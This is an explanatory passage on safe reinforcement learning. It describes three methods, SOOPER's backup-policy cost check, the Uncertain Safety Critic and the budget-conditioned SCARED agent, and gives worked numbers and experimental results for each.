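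SOOPER, an algorithm that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, gives the agent such a reason. It starts with a backup policy that is safe but mediocre, which might come from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action in the real world, the program checks whether

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of the cost to come < d

where d is the cost limit. The estimate assumes that the backup policy takes over after this action, and it includes an extra charge for uncertainty in the agent's model of the world. If the check fails, the backup policy takes control.

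Suppose the cost limit is 25, the agent has already incurred a cost of 10, and its model predicts another 12. Ignoring discounting, an uncertainty penalty of 6 brings the total to 28, so the backup policy takes over. If more data later reduce the penalty to 2, the total falls to 24 and the program allows the same action.

During planning, by contrast, the agent practises inside its learned model, where uncertainty adds a bonus instead of a penalty. A simulated attempt ends wherever the backup policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that policy would have collected. Unlike a learner that has quit a risky option, the agent therefore has an incentive to find routes that beat the backup policy without triggering it, and to visit places near the edge of what it knows.

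Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its cost limit in every episode and its average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, a model with accurate uncertainty estimates, and a backup policy that is at least as safe as the best policy in every state. They also tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within its cost limit throughout training and eventually earned roughly twice as much reward as its backup policy.

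This approach suits recoverable failures better than fatal ones. The limit applies to expected cost, so it does not rule out a single terrible accident, and the theory assumes that the agent can start each episode afresh. The car's initial caution came from its designers, not from early crashes. It is unclear whether SOOPER could free an agent that had already become too cautious through failure.

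The Uncertain Safety Critic, the one that Bethell and colleagues developed, makes a narrower change. The pessimism in its cost estimates depends on a score u for each state and action, which measures how strongly that sample would alter the critic. The weight on pessimism is then

log(1 + u) × 2 if the predicted cost is above average, and log(1 + u) otherwise

A sample with u = 1 and a high predicted cost gets a weight of 1.39, while one with u = 0.1 and a low predicted cost gets 0.10. Pessimism should therefore fade as the critic gathers data. It would not fade in places the agent never visits, so after each update the program picks out the most uncertain samples and fills in their costs from similar samples whose costs the critic predicts confidently. The agent was less safe without this step, with an average cost of 8.02 instead of 6.32 on the hardest button-pressing task.

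The safety gains are smaller than the headline figure of about 40% fewer violations suggests. On the easier button-pressing task, the agent with the new critic had a 37% lower cost than an agent with no safety critic, but a slightly higher cost than one with the uniformly pessimistic critic. The new critic's main benefit on that task was more reward for a similar level of risk.

A third approach lets users adjust an agent's level of caution after training. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Moeini, Kwon and colleagues train an agent called SCARED, which adapts to a new task by reading the history of its own attempts, without changing its network's weights. One of its inputs is the cost it may still incur in the current episode. The user sets the starting value, and the agent was trained with many different values.

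One test used a 9-by-9 grid with 25 hidden obstacles and gave the agent a budget for how many times it could step on them in an episode. The agent could see only its own position. The obstacles and the goal were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edges in the test, so the agent could not rely on remembered locations. With a larger budget it explored more boldly and earned more reward, and with a smaller one it was more careful. Even in its worst episode, the number of times it stepped on obstacles stayed close to the budget. The other methods that Moeini and colleagues tested did not respond consistently to the budget.

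An adjustable budget could also help diagnose over-caution. If an agent earns more reward as soon as its budget rises, the budget was holding it back. If it still leaves most of the larger budget unused, early experience may have made it cautious in a way that changing the budget cannot correct. SCARED also learned to use this setting only over a particular range of budgets and for the costs its designers included. Changing the budget for collisions would not make the agent more careful about a hazard that was never part of the cost.
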